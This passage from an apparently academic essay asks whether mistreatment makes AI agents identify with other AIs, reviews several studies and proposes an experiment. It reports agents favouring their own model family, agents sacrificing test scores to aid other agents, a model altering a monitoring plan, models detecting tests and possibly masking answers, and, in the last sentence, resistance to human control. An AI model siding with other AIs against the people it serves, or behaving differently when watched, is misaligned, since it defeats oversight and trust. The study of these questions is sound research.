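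Models sometimes respond when someone mistreats another AI. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) had models manage a second AI whose code drew insulting comments from a reviewer. Claude comforted this subordinate most often, but no model filed a complaint about the reviewer in more than 10 percent of trials. Filing a complaint takes more effort than writing a comforting sentence, and it could bring consequences.

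In experiments by Cassel and colleagues, Claude and Gemini showed more concern for AIs from their own model family than for other AIs, whereas Grok showed less concern for other Groks. A model's family may therefore matter more to it than AIs in general. Cassel and colleagues suggest that a model could also have better reason to trust AIs from its own family. They did not test whether insults strengthened the preference for the same family.

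Agents can also cooperate without any obvious mistreatment. In the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own test scores to help other agents. Cassel and colleagues suggest that these agents may have regarded the whole swarm as themselves. If so, they identified very strongly with their group before anyone discriminated against it. To show that mistreatment creates group identification, researchers would therefore need to measure identification beforehand.

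### Playing a part, being tested and forgetting

Human writing includes many stories of workers who turn against unfair bosses and persecuted people who stand together. A model trained on these stories may continue them when placed in a similar situation. Imas and colleagues accept that their agents may have taken on the persona of someone doing miserable work. In the experiment by Chua and colleagues, telling GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious changed its preferences more than training it to claim consciousness did. A few lines of instruction can therefore produce strong attitudes without any lasting change to the model.

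Barrie and Törnberg make a related criticism, arguing that researchers cannot distinguish social behavior in models from the repetition of training data. Chen replies that agents favored the other group after seeing their own group do so, which an agent reciting the usual findings on minimal groups would not do. This is a good reply for ordinary favoritism, but it is less convincing for persecution, because many stories include people who abandon a group that betrayed them.

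Playing a part is one explanation of why models might behave like mistreated people, so the objection is compatible with the claim that they do. It counts against the claim that mistreatment gives a model a lasting attachment to AIs, because a part that ends with the conversation is evidence that the attachment doesn't last.

Models may also recognize that they are in an experiment. Imas and colleagues found clear signs of this in some of their agents' writing. Random assignment does not solve the problem, because a manager who rejects good work six times without a reason looks more like part of a test than a manager who accepts it. The overworked agents may have been more likely to guess the purpose and write what they thought the researchers expected. They may instead have toned down their answers to seem safe, and then the true effect would be larger than the measured one.

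A further objection is that most models retain no memory between conversations, while the rejection-identification model concerns the effects of years of prejudice. The notes in the follow-up experiment offer one way to address this. But an agent can change simply because it reads in a note that managers are unfair. If a note by GPT-5.2 influenced Sonnet as much as one by an earlier Sonnet agent, there would be no reason to think that either model's identity had persisted from one agent to the next.

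Imas and colleagues reply that an attitude can affect decisions even if it is part of a role. An agent playing a resentful worker might judge insurance claims differently or work carelessly. They did not test this, but other experiments give it some support. Chen's agents gave up points to leave, and the model that Chua and colleagues trained changed a monitoring plan. However, the models' actions did not always match their earlier statements. Astra's answers expressed no wish to leave, but it then left every time, so studies of enacted attitudes need to measure actions too.

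### A decisive experiment

In a direct test, researchers should tell agents that they are AIs and let them work alongside humans on a shared platform. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 agents in one group and told them that everyone in the other group was human. But they also described each agent as a student at a school, so an agent could approach the task as a human character rather than as an AI.

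In the new experiment, each agent's manager would follow one of three rules: judge everyone fairly, reject good work from AIs and humans equally often, or reject good work only from AIs. A mistreated agent would lose the same number of points and have equally long conversations with its manager under either unfair rule. Any difference between the results of the two unfair rules would then come from discrimination, not from hard work or losing points.

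Half the agents under each rule would learn at the start that they could give up 3 of every 10 points to move to a neutral pool, where managers did not know who was an AI. They would still be AIs, but managers could not treat them differently for it, much as some people avoid discrimination by hiding a stigmatized identity. The other half would not have this option.

The main measure would be how much an agent gives up to help strangers. Each agent would divide ten points between itself and three participants who did not appear in its log: an AI, a human and one of unknown type. The points it kept would give it extra time on its own task. Including the participant of unknown type would help show whether an agent was giving more to AIs or only less to humans. The AI would come from another developer, so that loyalty to a model family would not be mistaken for loyalty to AIs in general.

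The researchers would ask the agent, before and after the rules took effect, how important being an AI was to it, how it felt about being one, and how close it felt to other AIs. They would report these ratings separately from its ratings of humans. Everyone in the log would share points evenly, so an agent that only copied the log would split its gifts evenly in every condition.

The table shows what the three theories predict about how many more points an AI stranger receives than a human stranger. The baseline is fair treatment with no way out.

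| Treatment | Way out | Rejection-identification | Identity first | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | No | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Fair | Yes | No change; few leave | No change; few leave | No change; few leave |
| Unfair to all | No | No change | No change | No change |
| Unfair to all | Yes | No change; few leave | No change; few leave | No change; few leave |
| Unfair to AIs | No | Large rise | No change | Little change |
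| Unfair to AIs | Yes | Smaller rise; some leave | No change; mainly weak identifiers leave | Fall; many leave |

The identity-first view also predicts that agents that identify more strongly with other AIs will report more discrimination when a manager's motives are unclear. Researchers could test this by emphasizing to some agents that they are AIs, and to others their individual character, before they start work, then giving them all the same ambiguous rejection.

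The large rise could also come from sympathy for AIs as victims. To test this, another set of agents should see managers mistreat only humans. If these agents favor human strangers as much as the earlier agents favored AI strangers, they are siding with victims of any kind. The rejection-identification model predicts extra help for AIs only when AIs are the targets.

To test whether the agents are role-playing, the researchers would present the same losses in two ways. One version would resemble a familiar story about an oppressed worker, with contemptuous managers and talk of prejudice. The other would use plain records showing that AIs lost points under a rule that did not apply to humans. If only the first version led the agents to help AIs more, they would probably be continuing the story. If both did, role-play would be a weaker explanation, although no wording could rule it out. The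 tasks should also look like ordinary paid work, and the researchers should compare agents that mentioned being tested with those that did not.

Finally, agents would make the same choices in a fresh session. Each would start with no record, a factual log, a note from an earlier agent on the same model, or a note from a different model. An effect that appears with a log but not without one depends on information in the prompt. If notes from the same model have a larger effect than equally detailed notes from another model, that would be better evidence that something like an identity had carried over. To study a lasting change inside the model, researchers would have to train it on the experience and then test it without any record.

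Such an experiment is feasible. If agents' choices had a standard deviation of 2 points, 250 sessions in each of the table's six conditions would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-point difference between two conditions. The theories also disagree about whether having a way out reduces the effect of discrimination. Detecting a half-point difference between two such effects would take about 500 sessions per condition, or 3,000 for each model. Imas and colleagues ran more than that in their main experiment. Researchers could then add a version in which they tell half the agents that their welfare matters. If Suleyman's concern is justified, discrimination should increase help for other AIs, or resistance to human control, more among these agents than among the rest.
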